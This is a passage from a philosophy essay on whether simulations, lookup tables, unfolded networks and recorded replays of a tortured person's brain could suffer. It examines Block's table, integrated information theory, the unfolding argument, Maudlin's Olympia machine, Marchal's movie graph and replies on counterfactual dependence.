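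His example concerns intelligence, but we can build a similar table for Smith's pain, listing what his body would do after every possible history of inputs. If the torturer stops early, the machine looks up a different line and Smith's body relaxes. In a replay, the screaming would continue. The table leaves out everything between the inputs and the outputs, including the fear and the memory of the previous second.

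One reply is that making the table required a mind. Block's programmers have to work out what a sensible person would say, so the intelligence in the answers is theirs. Similarly, the obvious way to fill in Smith's table is to simulate him through every history it covers. If he receives 10 bits of input a second, there are 2^600 possible one-minute histories, or about 4 × 10^180, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Aaronson discusses a similar table for a whole brain and assumes that it is much larger than the observable universe.

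Histories that begin the same way can share a simulation of their opening seconds, but filling in the table would still take about 4 × 10^180 seconds of simulated life. Some of those seconds would be agonizing and others wonderful. If simulated pain matters, building the table would be far worse than torturing Smith once.

That is a reason not to build the table, but it doesn't settle whether using the table afterwards hurts anyone. A table that came together by chance would give the same answers without any earlier simulation. The minds simulated to build an ordinary table explain why its answers are good, but not what happens during a lookup.

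Aaronson also asks whether it matters if anyone consults the table, and why it couldn't produce consciousness just by sitting there. If the table only has to exist, every experience Smith could have in that minute occurs even if nobody uses it, so the torturer adds no suffering by looking up a scream. If someone has to look up an entry, then finding one address and reading one line must be enough to produce a moment of agony.

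### From one table to billions

The commenter who imagined the table in space then divided it into smaller ones. A table for each major brain region could replace the single table for the whole brain, with a machine matching up the regions' results at short intervals. Smaller tables could each cover a group of neurons or a single neuron. The machine could also run the entire simulation by consulting a tiny table for a logic gate again and again.

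At the bottom of this series, looking things up is an ordinary way to compute. Commercial chips called field-programmable gate arrays build their logic out of small lookup tables, and nobody would deny that such a chip adds. If asr's simulation contains a victim when it runs on an ordinary processor, it is hard to see why running the simulation on one of these chips would remove the victim.

The size of the tables doesn't separate computing from retrieval. A brain with 86 billion neurons and 120 trillion synapses has an average of about 1,400 inputs per neuron. If each input is either active or silent, a full table for one neuron needs 2^1,400 rows, far more than the 2^600 histories in the table for a minute of Smith's life. But the neuron's table is only one part of the simulation, and its result helps determine what the machine looks up in other neurons' tables.

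Suppose we start with a table for each neuron, which gives the neuron's next state for every combination of its present state and inputs. We merge the tables in pairs, so each new table gives the next states of two neurons. After 37 rounds of merging, a single table gives the next state of the whole brain for every present state and every input. The machine still goes through all of Smith's brain states and uses each one to find the next.

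Chalmers's conditions allow this, at least as he stated them. If the machine keeps each neuron's state in a separate register, every neuron still has its own part of the machine, and changing one register changes the others as it should. He considered adding a requirement that a uniform mechanism lie behind each transition. A single table with an independent row for every brain state might fail that requirement, but then the heap problem returns, because it is unclear which round of merging goes too far.

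Turning the final table into one like Block's requires a different kind of change, in which the machine stops storing brain states and looks up its outputs from the history of inputs alone. It then has no register for any of Smith's neurons, so it fails Chalmers's conditions however he settles the question about mechanisms. A functionalist who accepts those conditions can therefore draw a fairly clear line between a machine that retrieves each state by means of the previous one, which can be computing Smith's mind, and a machine that retrieves only his outputs, which is not.

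A simulation can also mix computation with retrieval. One commenter imagined an AI that simulates people with as little computation as possible by saving every result and reusing it when the same situation recurs. As its store grows, it retrieves more and more of human life instead of computing it. The commenter doubted that this would be as good as simulating everyone in full, even if the saved computation allowed many more years of life. Chalmers's arguments about silicon chips imply that nothing is lost if the AI saves only the responses of single neurons, but if it saves whole conversations, the people in them may exist only when the conversations are first computed.

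### Removing the loops

Brains are full of feedback loops, in which a signal from one region affects another and comes back to change the first. Engineers call a network with such loops recurrent. In a feedforward network, signals only move forwards. A feedforward network can reproduce what a recurrent network does over a limited number of steps if it has a separate copy of the recurrent network's parts for each step.

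*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) gives a small example with two variables, x and y, each either 0 or 1. At each step, x takes the old value of y. If the input is 0, y takes the old value of x, and if the input is 1, y takes the opposite of that value. The output is x. Starting with both variables at 0, the inputs 1, 0, 1 produce the following steps.

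| Step | x | y | Next input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | |

A recurrent machine keeps x and y in two registers and overwrites them at each step. An unfolded machine has a separate pair of registers for every row of the table. Each pair determines the next, and the machine never overwrites any of them. Unfolding Smith's ten seconds would take 10,001 copies of his simulated brain, one for the starting state and one for each timestep.

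Unlike a recording, an unfolded network responds to every input until the copies run out, and each of its states produces the next. If the first input had been 0, the unfolded machine would have ended with x at 0 and y at 1, just as the recurrent one would. Changing the unfolded Smith's state at timestep 400 would change it at timestep 401. But no part of an unfolded network ever affects itself, even indirectly.

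### Integrated information theory

Giulio Tononi and others developed integrated information theory, or IIT, which holds that consciousness depends on the power a physical system has over itself. To apply it, we list the probability that each possible state of the system will lead to each other state. We then find the way of cutting the system in two that would destroy the least of the structure these probabilities describe. The more that cut would destroy, the larger Φ, the theory's measure of consciousness.

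In the recurrent machine, x affects y and y affects x, so cutting either connection changes what the machine can do. In the unfolded machine, later rows never affect earlier ones, so a cut that blocks only influence in that direction changes nothing, and Φ is zero. The two machines give the same outputs, but according to IIT only the recurrent one can be conscious.

In this theory, Φ depends on what a system could do, even when it isn't doing it. As Gidon and colleagues explain, a brain in which every neuron is silent can have a high Φ, provided the neurons could still affect one another. A clamp that prevents this lowers Φ even if it never injects current.

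*A Non-equilibrium Thermodynamic Framework of Consciousness* (2020) contrasts IIT with functionalism, which it describes as treating recurrent and feedforward networks alike if they have the same function. This description is correct if "function" means the relation between a system's inputs and outputs. It is less clear for Chalmers's version, which also requires a separate part for each component, because the unfolded machine has a new register for y at every step.

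Under integrated information theory (IIT), asr's sequence fails before it reaches the replay. Findlay and colleagues argued in 2024 that an ordinary computer can reproduce everything another system does without having the same experience, because the computer's circuits affect one another in a different pattern. If so, simulating Smith on such a computer changes that pattern as well as the material. Premise 3 can still be true, and a machine with artificial neurons wired like Smith's might suffer as he does.

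Kanai and Ma object that this verdict depends on treating the computer's physical components as the units. They suggest that a system's own units could be combinations of components, such as a weighted sum of several memory cells. The sum with the rocks and the djinn's coordinates both hide the victim's state in such combinations. Under IIT, overlapping systems can't all be conscious, and only the level of detail with the highest Φ counts. Without that rule, a simulated Smith could be conscious at the level of the simulation, whatever the circuits below it are like.

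### Whether anyone could tell

In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued that unfolding makes IIT untenable, along with other theories that tie consciousness to a particular causal structure. Their unfolding argument has four steps.

1. Scientists find out what people experience from their reports and other behaviour.
2. For any recurrent network, there is a feedforward network with the same behaviour.
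3. Behavioural experiments can't tell the two apart. Looking inside doesn't help, because scientists first need to know which internal processes go with experience.
4. A theory that says only the recurrent network is conscious is therefore either false or impossible to test.

The choice in the last step depends on whether the unfolded Smith's report that he is in agony is evidence of pain. If it is, it counts against IIT. If it isn't, it's unclear why the recurrent Smith's identical report should count in IIT's favour.

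A defender of IIT can answer that we have good reason to trust ordinary people's reports, and that the theory makes predictions about their brains, such as which regions contribute to experience. If those predictions succeed, we have some reason to believe what the theory implies about stranger systems. But the same predictions could follow from a rival theory in which loops matter only because they help brains produce the right responses. We couldn't decide between these theories by testing ordinary brains, so those tests wouldn't show whether the unfolded Smith is in pain.

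Kleiner and Erik Hoel extended this kind of argument to many more theories in *Falsification and Consciousness*. They considered replacing any system with another that gives the same reports but works differently inside. *No Substitute for Functionalism* (2020) replies with an example in which a Turing machine runs a program directly and a universal Turing machine runs it from a stored description. The universal machine goes through different states and may take more steps, but each of its runs corresponds to a run of the original machine with the same input and output. A functionalist theory can treat the two machines alike, so replacing one with the other doesn't make the theory's predictions conflict with their reports.

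This reply protects functionalism only as long as the differences between the machines don't matter to the theory. A functionalist who thinks that Block's table feels nothing therefore can't rely on it. The table produces the same reports as Smith, so no test of behaviour could confirm that it lacks his pain. The unfolding argument thus applies to Block's psychologism as much as to IIT, and anyone who uses it against IIT can't casually dismiss the possibility that the table feels something.

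Even if the argument works, it doesn't tell us whether to run the unfolded simulation. Scientists may have no use for a difference they can never detect, but someone making that decision still needs to know whether the simulation would hurt Smith.

### Identifying a system by its possible futures

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Canonical Functionalism*, accept that behaviour alone determines functional identity, provided we include everything a system would do in every possible future. They first fix the system's possible inputs and outputs. If the system is in state x and then receives a finite sequence of inputs w, its resulting output is b_x(w). Two states x and y count as the same functional state if b_x(w) = b_y(w) for every w, including the empty sequence. The system's canonical functional structure consists of the functional states it can reach from its starting state, with their outputs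 and the transitions between them.

Their example is a machine that tracks whether a number is even or odd.

| State | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | c | even |
| b | a | d | even |
| c | d | a | odd |
| d | c | b | odd |

An input of 0 leaves the output unchanged, and an input of 1 reverses it. No sequence of inputs can distinguish a machine that started in a from one that started in b, so a and b are one functional state, and c and d are another. The canonical structure has two states, "even" and "odd".

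Kanai and Ma proved that two systems with the same complete behaviour have the same canonical structure. Two histories of inputs lead to the same functional state exactly when they leave a system with the same pattern of possible responses, so its behaviour determines the whole structure. The two systems therefore can't differ in any conscious property that depends only on this structure.

A recurrent network and an unfolded network with the same complete behaviour therefore have the same canonical structure. A lookup table also has this structure if it contains an entry for every possible history and a rule for moving between entries. Kanai and Ma conclude that a functionalist who denies that the table is conscious must say what else consciousness requires. They don't claim that the table is conscious.

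The result is limited because the definition covers input sequences of any length. An unfolded network that runs for 10,000 steps has no response to the input at step 10,001, so its complete behaviour differs from that of a recurrent network that keeps going. Kanai and Ma say practical uses of the idea will need approximate or time-limited versions. The two networks would match under a version that stops at 10,000 steps.

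The verdict also depends on what counts as an input. If asr's simulation already includes the torture and needs no input except the passage of time, it has only one possible future. A replay with the same outputs has the same future, so the two have the same canonical structure. If an experimenter can intervene, for instance by giving the simulated Smith a painkiller, their structures differ, because the simulation would respond and the replay would continue unchanged. Kanai and Ma acknowledge that a theory of consciousness has to justify its choice of inputs and outputs.

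They say their view differs from behaviourism because it considers all of a system's possible behaviour, while a behaviourist might consider only its actual behaviour. But Block's machine was also meant to match a person in possible behaviour. The canonical structure follows entirely from a system's complete behaviour, so it can't contain the internal difference that Block thought was crucial.

A month later, Kanai and Ma called this construction incomplete, because it would probably miss differences in internal mechanism that matter for consciousness. They proposed a richer structure that also includes what would happen if someone changed or measured the system's internal parts. In their example, holding y at 1 means fixing a single register in the recurrent version, but a different register at every step in the unfolded version. The possible interventions don't match one to one, so the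 two machines now have different structures. A plain lookup table doesn't match the recurrent machine's structure either, because it has no part that plays the role of y.

This reverses the verdict on unfolding, though Kanai and Ma leave open whether having a lasting part for y matters to consciousness. There is some reason to doubt that it does. Many ordinary programs write each new timestep into fresh memory instead of overwriting the old one, so no memory cell holds y throughout. A strict version of the test would therefore distinguish two copies of asr's simulation that differ only in how they manage memory. Kanai and Ma could treat y as a unit that moves from cell to cell, but then it could also move from row to row of the unfolded machine, and the test would no longer distinguish the networks.

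Bishop and Nasuto criticize the broader approach on different grounds. They quote Kanai's slogan, "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not", and agree that a system's causal organization doesn't depend on an observer. But they argue that Kanai has only moved the abstraction from labels to causes, because two quite different physical systems could have the same causal organization. Someone who accepts substrate independence will think this should be possible. And what a system is made of can't settle the matter alone, since the clamped neurons in the thought experiment by Gidon and colleagues are made of the right material.

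## Counterfactual dependence and machinery that never moves

Many functionalists deny that a replay of Smith's agony computes it, because the replay wouldn't respond if somebody altered one of its states. Philosophers introduced requirements about how a system would respond to such changes so that rocks wouldn't count as computing everything. But these requirements imply that whether a machine is in pain can depend on parts of it that are doing nothing at the time. *Computation and Consciousness* (Maudlin, 1989) uses this implication to argue against computational theories of consciousness.

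### Maudlin's three theses

Maudlin worked with Turing machines. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape on which it reads and writes symbols, one place at a time. Its program is a table that gives, for each combination of state and symbol, what to write, where to move and which state to enter next.

He claimed that three theses can't all be true.

- Sufficiency: for any kind of experience, there is a program, a tape and a sequence of machine states such that any machine running that program on that tape through that sequence has the experience while it does so.
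- Necessity: a system has the experience only if it is describable as a Turing machine performing a nontrivial computation.
- Supervenience: two systems engaged in exactly the same physical activity over a period have the same experiences, if any, over that period.

The supervenience thesis is stricter than the general idea of supervenience because it concerns only a system's activity at the time of the experience. Maudlin's reason was that a toothache happens at a particular time and is complete while it lasts. Putting an object near a system shouldn't start or stop a toothache if the two never interact.

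Whether a machine is running a program depends partly on what it would do with other tapes, whereas the supervenience thesis concerns only what it does with this one. Maudlin asked, "What is the laziest machine that can be conscious?" He set out to show that a machine that can respond to every possible tape can be doing almost nothing with this one, even though such a machine would seem to need a great deal of activity.

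He allowed that water in pipes might feel pain, so his argument didn't depend on some materials being too absurd to be conscious. He also refused to count trivial changes, such as a rock sitting on a table for another minute, as changes of state.

### Building Olympia

Maudlin started with Klara, a machine that already runs the program. He imagined Klara as clockwork, possibly as large as the solar system. Its tape is a row of water troughs, each full or empty. Klara detects whether a trough is full by lowering a float, and can fill or drain the trough.

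Next, he arranged the troughs in the order the run will visit them and gave Klara a map of the changes. If the run returns to an earlier trough, a second trough can stand next in line, connected to the earlier one by a pipe that keeps their water levels equal. Klara's head then only has to move along the row.

A program with three troughs shows how the rest works. It tracks whether the number of full troughs so far is even or odd. It has two states, Even and Odd, and starts in Even. It switches state at a full trough and stays in the same state at an empty one. It then leaves the trough full if it is now in Odd and empty if it is now in Even. Suppose the troughs start full, empty and full.

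| Trough | Contents | State on arrival | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full | Even | Leave it full | Odd |
| 2 | Empty | Odd | Fill it | Odd |
| 3 | Full | Odd | Drain it | Even |

Nobody thinks this program feels anything. It stands in for one that, according to the computationalist, produces a toothache.

Because we know the whole run in advance, a much simpler device can reproduce it. Maudlin imagined an armature that travels along the row with a running hose. A cover keeps the water out of trough 1, the hose fills trough 2, and the armature knocks a rod that opens the drain of trough 3. The troughs end up full, full and empty, as Klara would have left them. But the armature would move the same way whatever the troughs contained. At most it computes a constant function, so by the necessity thesis it has no toothache.

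Maudlin then added machinery that would take over if the tape were different.

1. Put a float in each trough, and use a latch to hold it where the water level will be when the armature arrives. In the example, the floats are up, down and up.
2. Have the armature release each latch as it arrives. If the water is at the expected level, the float stays where it is.
3. Build four copies of Klara, and jam each with a block of wood between its gears. Three of them wait at the troughs in the states Even, Odd and Odd. The fourth waits in Even, ready to continue when the armature has finished.
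4. Run a chain from each float to the block in the copy at that trough, so that any movement of the float pulls the block out.
5. Add a return chain that stops the armature as soon as any copy starts.

If the troughs are numbered from zero, a run that ends at trough N needs N + 2 copies. Maudlin called the whole machine Olympia, after the automaton in E. T. A. Hoffmann's story *The Sandman*.

Olympia now counts as being in the state Odd if an unjammed copy is in Odd or the armature is passing trough 2 or 3. It counts as being in Even if an unjammed copy is in Even or the armature is passing trough 1.

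We can check that Olympia runs the program by asking what would happen if trough 2 had been full. The armature passes trough 1 as before and releases the latch at trough 2. The float rises and frees the copy waiting in Odd, which stops the armature. This copy finds a full trough, switches to Even and drains it. At trough 3 it switches back to Odd and leaves the trough full. The result is full, empty and full, as the program requires, whereas the armature alone would have left full, full and empty. Olympia also produces the right result for every other starting tape.

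Olympia is enormous, but it needs only one more Klara for each extra step, so it doesn't grow exponentially as Block's lookup table does. If a Turing machine visited every bit of asr's stored brain state once per timestep, Smith's ten seconds would take about 10^19 steps, and Olympia would need about that many Klaras.

### How the contradiction arises

Suppose Olympia runs a toothache program on the expected tape. By the sufficiency thesis, it has a toothache. But the only activity is the armature moving, water flowing in and out, and latches opening and closing. The copies of Klara don't move, and their gears needn't even touch.

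If we remove the copies and run the armature again, the physical activity is the same, so by the supervenience thesis there is still a toothache. But the armature alone performs only a trivial computation, so by the necessity thesis there is no toothache.

Maudlin expected computationalists to give up supervenience, because the other two theses express their own view. He therefore looked for changes to Olympia so slight that it would be hard to believe they affected a toothache.

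In his argument by addition, a thin strip of metal hangs between the gears of each jammed copy without touching them. If a float pulled out the wooden block, the gears would turn, hit the strip and jam again. The strips therefore stop Olympia from responding correctly to other tapes, so the computationalist must say that the toothache has gone, even though no gear ever reaches a strip on the expected tape.

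In Maudlin's argument by subtraction, the chains rust as Olympia repeats the run, until they would break instead of pulling out the blocks. From then on, the computationalist has to say that the runs are painless, although nothing pulls on the chains in any run. Maudlin's objection is that rust on an unused chain shouldn't affect the toothache at all, so a gradual effect is as puzzling as a sudden one. Although this resembles a heap argument, saying that the toothache fades as the chains weaken therefore doesn't answer it.

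A computationalist might say that adding the strip does change the physical activity, because it changes what would have happened in other circumstances. Maudlin replied with the example of a pinball machine in which a ball launched the same way always follows the same path. If we remove some pins that the ball never comes near, a ball launched differently might go somewhere else, but this ball's path stays the same, and so does a physicist's explanation of it.

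The same issue arises for brains. Suppose researchers record every neuron's firing during two periods, and the recordings match exactly. They would infer that the person had the same experience both times. On the computational view, they should first check that nobody cut a connection between the two periods, even one that played no part in the recorded activity. *Consciousness, counterfactual robustness and absurdity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers whether removing the neurons a person isn't using while being tortured could "turn off the lights".

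A version of Olympia is fairly easy to write for asr's replay. The timesteps are already on disk, so one standby copy of the simulation program is enough. Before loading each timestep, the machine checks whether the brain state in memory matches the recording. If it doesn't, the standby program takes over and calculates the next state from whatever is in memory. As long as nobody interferes, this program never runs. Someone who thinks a replay needs only the right counterfactual dependence to produce suffering would have to say that adding the standby program turns a harmless replay into torture.

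### Keeping causes and giving up programs

Maudlin concluded that running a program can't be sufficient for any experience, but his argument leaves open whether silicon or hydraulic brains could be conscious.

He described a series of increasingly abstract views. On the first, electrical signals between neurons matter, whether the neurons are living or silicon. A more abstract view allows any kind of signal, such as pulses of water, as long as the pattern of causes is the same. The computational view doesn't need a signal. On this view, a slack but sound chain carries information to a jammed copy of Klara and a slack, rusty one doesn't, even though no force passes along either, because the sound chain would have pulled out the block if the water level had been different.

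Maudlin thought this last step abandoned the main insight of functionalism, that the causes of behaviour matter as well as the behaviour. The idle copies don't cause anything Olympia does on the expected tape, so a functionalism about active causes can ignore them. Maudlin found this kind of functionalism much more plausible. He allowed that the right computational structure might still be necessary for consciousness, but then the active parts would have to provide that structure.

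On this view, adding a standby program to asr's replay makes no difference, because the stored states still don't produce one another.

Some computationalists might stop applying their theory to consciousness but keep it for intelligence and understanding, which seem to depend more on what a system could do. Maudlin doubted that this would help. Suppose Olympia writes a sentence with the metal strips out of the way, then writes it again in the same way with the strips in place. The theory would imply that Olympia means something by the sentence only the first time.

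### Deleting the branches a robot never takes

Bishop reached a similar problem by changing a robot's program in small steps. He imagined a robot, R1, whose program is supposed to make it conscious. For a fixed period it looks at a red square and keeps reporting the colour. Since the input is known in advance, a programmer can go to each point where the program branches and delete the branch the robot won't take, leaving a fixed step. After enough deletions, the result is R2, which can go through only one sequence of states.

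If R1 has a vivid experience of red and R2 has none, the experience must fade or vanish somewhere in the series. But Bishop argued that two neighbouring robots differ only in states that neither enters, and he concluded that R2 has the same experience as R1. He also thought that any open physical system can match a fixed sequence of states, so he inferred that functionalism implies that far too many things have experience.

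But the deletions remove more than unused states. Suppose an instruction sends R1 to state 5 if the square is red and to state 9 if it is blue. Replacing this with "go to state 5" removes state 9, which R1 never enters, but also removes the test for colour, which R1 does carry out. The programmer could have kept the test and deleted only what happens in state 9. That robot would still react to a blue square, even if it only crashed. Someone who cares about active causes can therefore say that deleting state 9 is harmless while deleting the test is not.

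Chalmers instead granted that something like Bishop's series is possible, but thought the deletions would gradually destroy the robot's beliefs and other cognitive states. His argument about replacing neurons relied on a rational person who would be badly wrong about their own fading experience. If the robot's reports no longer express beliefs, the robot doesn't have to be wrong in that way in the middle of Bishop's series.

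Bishop tried to show that losing sensitivity to input can't matter by itself. If a fault left the robot R1's image store permanently showing a red square, R1 would report red whatever was in front of it. But its program would be reading the same data as when it really saw red, so it should have the same experience, like a hallucination of red. Chalmers replied that such a robot's thinking could still respond to changes, as a blind person's can, so it isn't like a clockwork toy. Gidon and colleagues draw the same distinction between wearing glasses that make everything look green, which changes the input but leaves the computation intact, and having a device fix the activity of every cortical neuron.

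If Bishop is right about his series, somebody could strip the simulation of Smith down to what it needs for one known input without changing his suffering. If Chalmers is right, the same edits would gradually remove Smith, even though the program still printed the same screams.

### The movie graph

Bruno Marchal published a related argument in French a year before Maudlin's paper. *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (Standish, 2016) describes it in roughly these steps.

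1. A network of artificial neurons on a glass plate performs a conscious computation, and the neurons signal to one another with light.
2. A camera films the network.
3. Somebody cuts the connections one after another while a projector plays the film onto the plate, so that every neuron still lights up on time.
4. The plate now has no useful effect, so somebody removes it and leaves the film playing.
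5. The projected light has no further role either, so somebody switches off the lamp.
6. Only a moving strip of film remains. But motion is relative, so a stationary film and a moving observer should do equally well.

If the experience survived all of this, it would depend on whether an observer moved past a strip of film. Marchal agreed with Maudlin that the belief that experience depends on computation conflicts with the belief that it depends on physical activity, but he gave up the second belief. On his view, an experience belongs to a computation as a mathematical object and doesn't need physical activity to produce it. Playing the film doesn't produce the experience at that time and place.

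The argument is part of a larger project that began with Marchal's invention of the universal dovetailer, a program that runs every possible program a step at a time, returning to each repeatedly. If experience is computation, a universe that ran the dovetailer for long enough would contain every possible human experience, whatever the hardware was made of. Marchal argued that the physical world we observe would then depend on the mathematics of computation. A critic could object that the universe may be too small to run the program for long enough. Marchal meant the movie graph to show that the underlying matter explains nothing even if the universe is too small.

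Marchal's argument needs a stronger premise than Maudlin's does. Standish takes physical supervenience to mean that two machines going through the same states must have the same experience. Maudlin requires the same physical activity, and replacing the neurons' signals with light from a projector changes that activity. Someone who thinks experience depends on active causes can say that the experience begins to disappear at the third step, as it would if a machine took over the firing of a living brain. Switching off the lamp changes the activity again. Marchal's argument is therefore a good objection to the idea that a sequence of states is enough for experience, but it doesn't show that experience is independent of matter.

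Standish also considers the many-worlds interpretation, on which other tapes would occur in other branches. The copies of Klara start moving in those branches, so they aren't idle. But the branches can't affect one another in any useful way, and it's unclear why a machine moving in one should help produce a toothache in another. Standish adds that the many worlds together would contain all possible human experiences, which is another way to reach Marchal's conclusion about matter.

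If Marchal is right, the computation behind Smith's agony exists as mathematics whatever anyone does, so rewriting the original simulation can't remove the agony and running it can't create it. As with Kochanski's view of unrun universes, this would remove the usual reason for not running the simulation.

### Whether the water moves the armature

In *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991), Barnes replied that a system computes only if its input is an active cause of what it does. Klara's movements depend on whether it finds water, but Olympia's armature keeps going regardless. Olympia therefore isn't computing when it runs on the expected tape, so the sufficiency thesis doesn't imply that it has a toothache, and there is no contradiction.

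This reply keeps a computational theory by making active causation part of what counts as computation. The resulting theory is close to the functionalism that Maudlin thought would survive, so much of the remaining disagreement is about whether to call it computational.

But the water in the troughs helps to keep the armature moving. When the armature unlatches the float at trough 1, the water holds the float up. If the float fell, a copy of Klara would start running and stop the armature. Philosophers call this double prevention, because the water prevents something that would have prevented the armature from moving. It is common in brains, where one neuron can allow another to fire by inhibiting a third that was suppressing it.

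Barnes needs a reason to count this kind of prevention as active causation in a brain but not in Olympia. If it counts in both, the metal strips matter again, because a strip would change what the input causes even though nothing touches it. With a strip in its gears, the copy could never have stopped the armature, so the water prevents nothing by holding up the float.

If double prevention doesn't count, neither the plain replay nor the replay with a standby program meets Barnes's condition, but the sum with the rocks does.

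### Multiplying by zero

Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations* (1993), argued that Maudlin's reasoning would rule out far too much. A machine of tanks and hoses could multiply two numbers, each represented by a water level. If one of the numbers always happens to be zero, the answer is always zero, and the machine only has to knock out stoppers. A much simpler device could make the same movements. Only some extra tanks and floats make the machine a multiplier, and they do nothing while one number is zero.

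Hardcastle said that Maudlin's reasoning would rule out any computational account of multiplication. She thought he had confused a program with a particular calculation. A particular calculation depends only on what the machine is doing now, but running the multiplication program also depends on what the machine would do with other inputs.

She applied the same distinction to consciousness. Having a particular experience depends only on present activity, but being a conscious system also requires being able to have other experiences in other circumstances. The armature alone therefore has the experience, although it isn't a conscious system. If the wind briefly blew the leaves in her garden into a pattern that matched her brain state on waking, the leaves would have an experience too.

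Hardcastle said she saw no conflict among the three theses, but her answer gives up necessity, because it allows a device that performs only a trivial computation to have an experience. Maudlin could also reply that toothaches and multiplication are different. "Running a multiplication program" partly describes what a machine would do in other circumstances, so it makes sense to say that two machines are making the same movements and only one is running the program. It is odd to say that two machines are making the same movements and only one feels a toothache.

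Her distinction gives little reason to think that a replay of Smith is harmless, because the replay could contain his agony even if the machine isn't a conscious system in her sense. The example of the leaves also raises the problem of decoding maps again. Unless we limit how leaves can be matched to neurons, any garden with leaves moving in the wind will contain agony.

### Oracles and dispositions

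Klein points out that Maudlin's target is a fairly narrow form of computationalism, the claim that some Turing machine can be conscious. In *Olympia and Other O-Machines*, he argues that Olympia is the wrong kind of machine to refute that claim. Turing also described O-machines, whose "oracle" supplies certain answers in a single step instead of working them out. Klein classes a machine that only reproduces a prepared series of changes as an O-machine, even if it would behave like a Turing machine in other circumstances.

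Klein's reason is that a machine's basic operations are the places where one could intervene in it. In Klara, we could change the current state or the rule that determines the next one. While the armature is running, there is no such rule to change, only a cover or a rod that somebody put in place beforehand. Klein accepts that Olympia computes something, but denies that this tells us anything about machines that get their results by a Turing machine's own operations.

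To use this reply, a computationalist has to restrict the sufficiency thesis to machines with the right basic operations. The replay with a standby program would then fall outside the thesis, so we couldn't infer that it contains a victim. It might still contain one, because a machine could feel pain for some other reason. Many ordinary programs also save results and look them up later, so the computationalist would have to say how much of Smith's simulation could come from an oracle.

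Klein has also defended a dispositional account of implementation, which makes much of the idle machinery unnecessary. Salt exercises its disposition to dissolve when it dissolves in water, whether or not there is more salt in the next jar. Similarly, we could say that a machine carries out a step of a program when its active parts exercise the disposition that the step describes. The machine could then run the program on some inputs without containing the machinery for all the others.

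On an account like this, a jammed copy of Klara doesn't help the armature compute, and a metal strip inside the copy doesn't interfere with the computation. Deleting state 9 from Bishop's robot makes no difference while the square is red, but deleting the colour test does, because the robot was using that test. One difficulty is deciding which parts are exercising a disposition, and the float that the water holds up is a borderline case.

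### Projecting a recording onto a working mind

Muhlestein (2013), in *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness*, describes a case in which every part keeps working normally. Woody is a simulated man whose program takes any random numbers it needs from a stored table, so it always does the same thing with the same input. When the experimenters give him the smell of a rose and ask whether he is conscious and whether he smells anything, he answers yes to both.

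They then run Woody on a huge grid that plays the Game of Life. Each cell has a lamp, detectors for the light from its eight neighbours, and a circuit that applies the rules. They film the lamps, reset the grid, and run it again with the same input while projecting the film onto it in perfect alignment.

Some of the projected light scatters into the neighbouring detectors. Where the film shows a lit lamp, the neighbours will detect light even if that lamp is off, so the grid can no longer respond properly to a different input. But with the original input, the film always matches the lamps, so each circuit receives the same signals as before and computes the same next state from them. Muhlestein also suggested dimming the lamps to keep the total light the same, while leaving the lamps and the projector each bright enough to trigger the detectors alone.

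If consciousness requires responding correctly to every possible input, Woody stops being conscious when the projector comes on. Muhlestein then added a device that watches the input and switches the projector off if the input is not the expected one. The system as a whole can now respond correctly again, so Woody should regain consciousness, although nothing has changed in the grid. The experimenters could also replace the device with a promise to switch off the projector before changing the input, and then the extent to which Woody is conscious would depend on how reliably they keep their promises.

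Muhlestein concluded that a purely computational account of consciousness is unsatisfactory. His example also shows that counterfactual dependence is different from causation. If two people throw stones at a window at the same moment, and either stone would have broken it, the breakage doesn't depend on either throw alone. Yet both stones hit the window and help to break it. Similarly, Woody's lamps still cause what happens in the neighbouring cells, even though the film would have had the same effect.

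A functionalism based on active causes can therefore say that Woody still smells the rose, and so can an account based on dispositions. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, and each cell can likewise keep its disposition to respond to its neighbours while the projector hides it. Both views treat Woody differently from asr's replay, whose stored states never influenced one another. On either view, a torturer couldn't make a working simulation of Smith harmless by projecting a film of it back onto the machine.

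These views must treat some absences as causes. In the Game of Life, a lit cell goes dark if fewer than two of its neighbours are lit, so dark neighbours can help cause a cell to go dark. A theory that counted only flashes of light would leave out much of Woody's computation, just as a theory that counted only firing neurons would leave out what silent ones contribute.

### Accepting that unused parts matter

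The remaining reply is to reject Maudlin's supervenience thesis and accept that experience depends partly on possibilities that never happen. Chrisley defended this reply to Bishop in a 2006 talk, *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness*. Chalmers pointed out that it is already hard to see how any physical property gives rise to experience, and he thought the connection is not much more mysterious if some of the relevant properties are dispositions.

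Maudlin's evidence for the supervenience thesis also comes from ordinary brains, where the active neurons come with many unused capacities. He noted that stimulating parts of the brain can cause pains, and that recordings of brain activity match what people are experiencing. These findings can't show that the activity would be enough without the unused capacities. *Re: Implementation*, a mailing-list post, makes a similar objection. It grants that the thesis is probably true of human brains but argues that it fails for Olympia because Maudlin contrived the machine so elaborately.

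Maudlin warned that computationalists lose one of their best arguments if they give up the thesis that only the pattern of activity matters. Their claim that replacing neurons with silicon changes nothing seems to rely on that thesis. This may be true of some versions of the argument, but Chalmers required each chip to respond to every input as the neuron would have, so his version preserves the unused capacities as well as the activity.

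The reply is still hard to accept in detail. If each copy of Klara is as large as the solar system, some of the metal strips are many light-hours from the armature. Sliding a distant strip into place would end the toothache at once, before light from the strip could reach the armature. Olympia would behave the same way with or without the toothache, so nobody could use this to send a message, and no report from Olympia could confirm that the strip had worked.

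Gidon and colleagues connect their idle clamp to a case by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Jones plans to do something immoral, and a hidden device in his brain will make him do it if he changes his mind. He doesn't change his mind, so the device never acts. Frankfurt thought Jones was responsible even though he couldn't have done otherwise. Gidon and colleagues replace the device with a clamp set in advance to the exact activity Jones's neurons will have anyway. If consciousness requires possible neural activity that never occurs, Jones may do the same thing for the same reasons with less experience, or none.

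Before hurting Smith, a torturer could fit each of Smith's neurons with a clamp set to force the activity that the torture is about to cause. The clamps never act, because the neurons follow that activity anyway. The torturer could then argue in his defence that the clamps spared Smith the pain, and anyone who thinks consciousness depends on what the whole system could have done has to take that claim seriously.

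## Encrypted minds

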